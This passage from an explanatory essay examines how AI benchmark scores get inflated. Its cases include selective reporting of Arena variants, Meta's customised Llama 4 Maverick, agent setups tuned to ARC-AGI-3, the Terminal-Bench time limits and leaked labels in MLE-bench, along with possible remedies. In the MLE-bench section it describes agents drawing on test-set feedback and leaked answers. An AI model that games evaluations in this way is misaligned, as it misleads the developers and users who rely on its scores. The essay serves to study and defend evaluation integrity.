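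In their simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the published score by about 50 points. The site's operators, Arena, replied that the effect was only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it would shrink to zero as new votes arrived.

The estimates differ mainly because the operators assumed that all variants were equally good, while Singh and colleagues assumed that some were better than others. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and each variant receives $n$ votes, the best of $N$ has an expected lead over the average variant of about

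$$z_N \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \frac{347^2}{n}}$$

where $z_N$ is again the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, about 2.25 for 50 variants. The second term under the root is the noise in the votes. With 3,000 votes per variant, the formula gives:

| Spread of true scores, σ | Expected lead of the best of 50 | Part due to luck | Part that is real on the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 points | 14 points | 0 |
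| 20 points | 47 points | 4 points | 43 points |

Singh and colleagues give somewhat higher figures for these two cases, 17.7 and 56 points, because they use an approximation that overstates the maximum.

New votes after the release remove the part of the advantage due to luck, as the operators say, but they leave the other 43 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in support of the operators, accepts this because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defence is fair if the aim is to please Arena visitors, but the 43 points measure how well a variant suits those visitors and their prompts, and some of the advantage may disappear on other tasks. A competitor that tests only one model is also at a disadvantage on the leaderboard, even if its range of models is no worse.

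Singh and colleagues tried this on the real Arena with Cohere's models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The Arena's operators correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that published only the higher score would still have ranked above those four models until enough new votes arrived. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

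Companies that test more models also collect more of the visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. About 7.3% of a sample of prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with seven billion parameters, changing only the share of Arena data in the final stage of training:

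| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard has 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. In this experiment, a language model judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The Arena's operators objected that this test involves no human votes, so the gain might not appear on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate closely with the Arena's. They interpret the flat scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as evidence that the gain was specific to the Arena. But the Arena data may also have improved the model's answers to open-ended questions elsewhere, which a multiple-choice test would not measure.

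Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a company could test, for example to three at a time. The Arena's April 2026 rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let all providers test several variants and see the results privately. If people voted on a model before its release, its score is now preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects for lucky scores, but companies can still choose the variant that best suits the Arena.

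### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta promoted its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with an Arena score of 1,417 from a version that differed from the one it released. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". The Arena's operators later said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

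The operators published more than 2,000 of the votes with the prompts and answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When the operators added the released version, it ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

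Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that the Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions. The votes were genuine and showed that visitors liked the experimental version, but anyone who downloaded Maverick because of its score received a different model. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports. This is per-workload tuning in which the whole model changes between benchmarks, with the results presented as if they came from a single model.

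Under the Arena's 2026 rules, a company that wants a score listed before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The operators remove the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ.

### Setups that change an agent's score

An agent's software gives its language model instructions, tools, a time limit and sometimes stored knowledge. These are the closest parallel to an optimiser's hyperparameters. A team can tune them to one benchmark without changing the model, so the score reflects both the model and the software.

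Results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in interactive environments, show how large the effect can be. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Both scores are legitimate. The higher one shows what the model can do with software that suits it, and the lower one allows comparison with models tested in the same way. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. Astra therefore trails Fable by about 9 points when both use the standard setup, but appears to lead by 21 points if its adapted score is compared with Fable's standard one.

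Adapting the setup to a model may also be useful beyond the benchmark. If the new setup helps Astra with other long tasks, Astra's users will benefit, much as users of an optimiser benefit from a good default learning rate. But a setup that contains hints about ARC-AGI-3's environments would help only on ARC-AGI-3. The scores alone do not show which kind of adaptation produced the gain.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Terminal-Bench tests agents on practical tasks in isolated computing environments, and most have a five-minute limit. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes an entry that seemed to have taken first place in September 2025. The company OpenBlock Labs had given its agent, OB-1, 30 minutes for every task. This raised the limit on 75 tasks, lowered it on three and left two unchanged.

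OB-1's first score was not comparable with the others because it had used longer limits. The organisers believed that the company had acted in good faith. They replaced the score with a footnote, clarified the rules and asked for a new run. One day after their original post, they announced that OB-1 had returned to first place with the correct limits.

### The MLE-bench dispute

MLE-bench tests agents' machine-learning engineering on 75 past Kaggle competitions. Its main score is the share of competitions in which an agent's predictions would have earned a medal. According to OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, Kaggle does not release its hidden test data, so the benchmark splits each competition's public training data into new training and test sets. The new test answers are therefore already online, as are many winning solutions.

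Some of the benchmark's files also contain the answers. One competition asks agents to predict whether people who requested a free pizza online received one, and a field with the giver's username reveals the outcome. OpenAI lists four competitions with such leaks, which could raise an agent's score by up to 5.3 percentage points. It postponed fixing them until a second version so that existing results would remain comparable.

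In early 2026 an agent called Disarray led the MLE-bench table with medals in 77.8% of the competitions, ahead of LoongFlow with 62.7%. OpenAI had marked both for known leakage, as it did when a team itself reported using leaked test labels. The maintainers later moved Disarray to a separate table because it had used test-set feedback, according to warlockee (2026) in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*. Such feedback allows the adaptive overfitting that people had feared on Kaggle, but a program can repeat the process continuously.

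A mark that depends on self-reporting puts honest teams at a disadvantage, because a team that uses the same method and says nothing keeps its place in the main table. Participants argued over exactly this problem when BenMyoung, in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, submitted a score for Cobra Agent, made by the company Dalpha. It would have been the top result. Other participants asked about two things:

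- **Access to test scores.** The agent checked the format of its answers with a command that also calculates the score and medal thresholds, although MLE-bench provides a checker that hides them. BenMyoung replied that the software discarded the score and told the agent only whether the file was valid. Part of that software is not public, so outsiders could not confirm this.
- **Similarity to a winning solution.** On a competition called AI4Code, Cobra Agent scored between 0.855 and 0.861. According to a commenter, no other agent had scored above 0.836, and a bronze medal required 0.853. The commenter listed six design choices in Cobra Agent's code that also appear in the solution that won the competition in 2022.

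The commenter did not accuse Dalpha of cheating, and noted that a language model could have learned the winning solution from public text during training, in which case the cause would be contamination even if the agent itself were clean. The commenter also asked whether the agent contained prompts or stored solutions for particular competitions, but BenMyoung did not address this in later replies. BenMyoung had earlier described the entry as a combination of the company's existing modules "tuned for the MLE-Bench setting".

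Other participants objected that some ranked agents came with stored model recommendations for the benchmark's tasks. AlgoPerf's questions about information and action apply here too. Advice to try decision trees on tabular data would help with new competitions, while a stored copy of the winning AI4Code design would help only with that competition. A knowledge base can contain both kinds of information, so judges would need to read it or test the agent on competitions held after its developers froze it.

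The maintainers paused new submissions in April 2026 while they revised the process. Warlockee's May submission included a declaration that the software showed the agent no signals from the hidden test.

### Private, renewed and varied questions

A private test set protects against contamination because developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, but this protection weakens with use. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send the GSM1k questions to the companies' servers. They expected the companies not to train on the questions, but held back some extra problems in case they did. A private test set also does not stop a company from testing 27 variants of a model on it and publishing only the best score.

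The main drawback of private tests is that outsiders cannot inspect the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, among the private evaluators, which hide some or all of their evaluation process. Hidden mistakes are a serious concern because even careful people write many faulty questions. When Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of related questions that had passed their earlier checks, they removed 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording or wrong answers. MLE-bench's leaks are listed publicly, but outsiders cannot report similar faults in a private test.

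Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions keeps memorised answers from accumulating, provided the replacements are new. Programs can easily generate new questions by changing the numbers in a template, but Zhang and colleagues point out that this covers only a small part of the possible problems. People write more varied questions, but on the Arena they often repeat old ones.

Renewing a benchmark's prompts also makes scores from different dates harder to compare. Singh and colleagues found that the share of English prompts on the Arena fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. In their simulation of four models on a changing mix of two tasks, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because that model's score still reflected the old mix. On the real Arena, 205 of 243 public models averaged ten or fewer votes during seven weeks in spring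 2025.

Variants of a question help to detect answers that depend on familiar wording. Kelly and colleagues grouped their 544 questions into 136 families of four, which differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. They sampled six answers to each question. If $c$ of them are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

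A question with five correct answers out of six scores 5/15, or one-third. A family's score is the product of its four question scores, so one wrong answer among 24 lowers it from 100% to 33%. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the average would be about 61%, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

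The score measures weak spots more than everyday reliability, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong. Variants also take a lot of work to produce. The team wrote 1,575 questions, in 315 families of five, and discarded about two-thirds of the questions. Developers could train on the variants too if all were public, so the team released only 28 of the 136 remaining families.

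### Standard setups and disclosure

None of these measures stops a team from giving its agent more time or a faster machine. Kelly and colleagues avoid the problem by testing every model without tools or special instructions, but their results therefore provide little evidence about agents. MLE-bench recommends but does not require a limit of 24 hours on one modest graphics processor, and the runs on its early-2026 leaderboard lasted between 12 and 36 hours.

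Requiring every entry to use the same setup would make results comparable, but it would favour models that suit that setup. Publishing both a standard and an adapted result, as with Astra's two scores, avoids this trade-off. SPEC's base and peak scores for processors work in much the same way.

Requiring teams to disclose their methods lets readers see what produced a score, including any stored knowledge. Disclosure can also expose a company's commercial methods, which is why Dalpha was reluctant to publish its agent's internal workings. Teams' declarations may also be inaccurate. Organisers could check them by running each entry themselves, but three runs of all 75 MLE-bench competitions at 24 hours each would take up to 5,400 machine-hours per entry.
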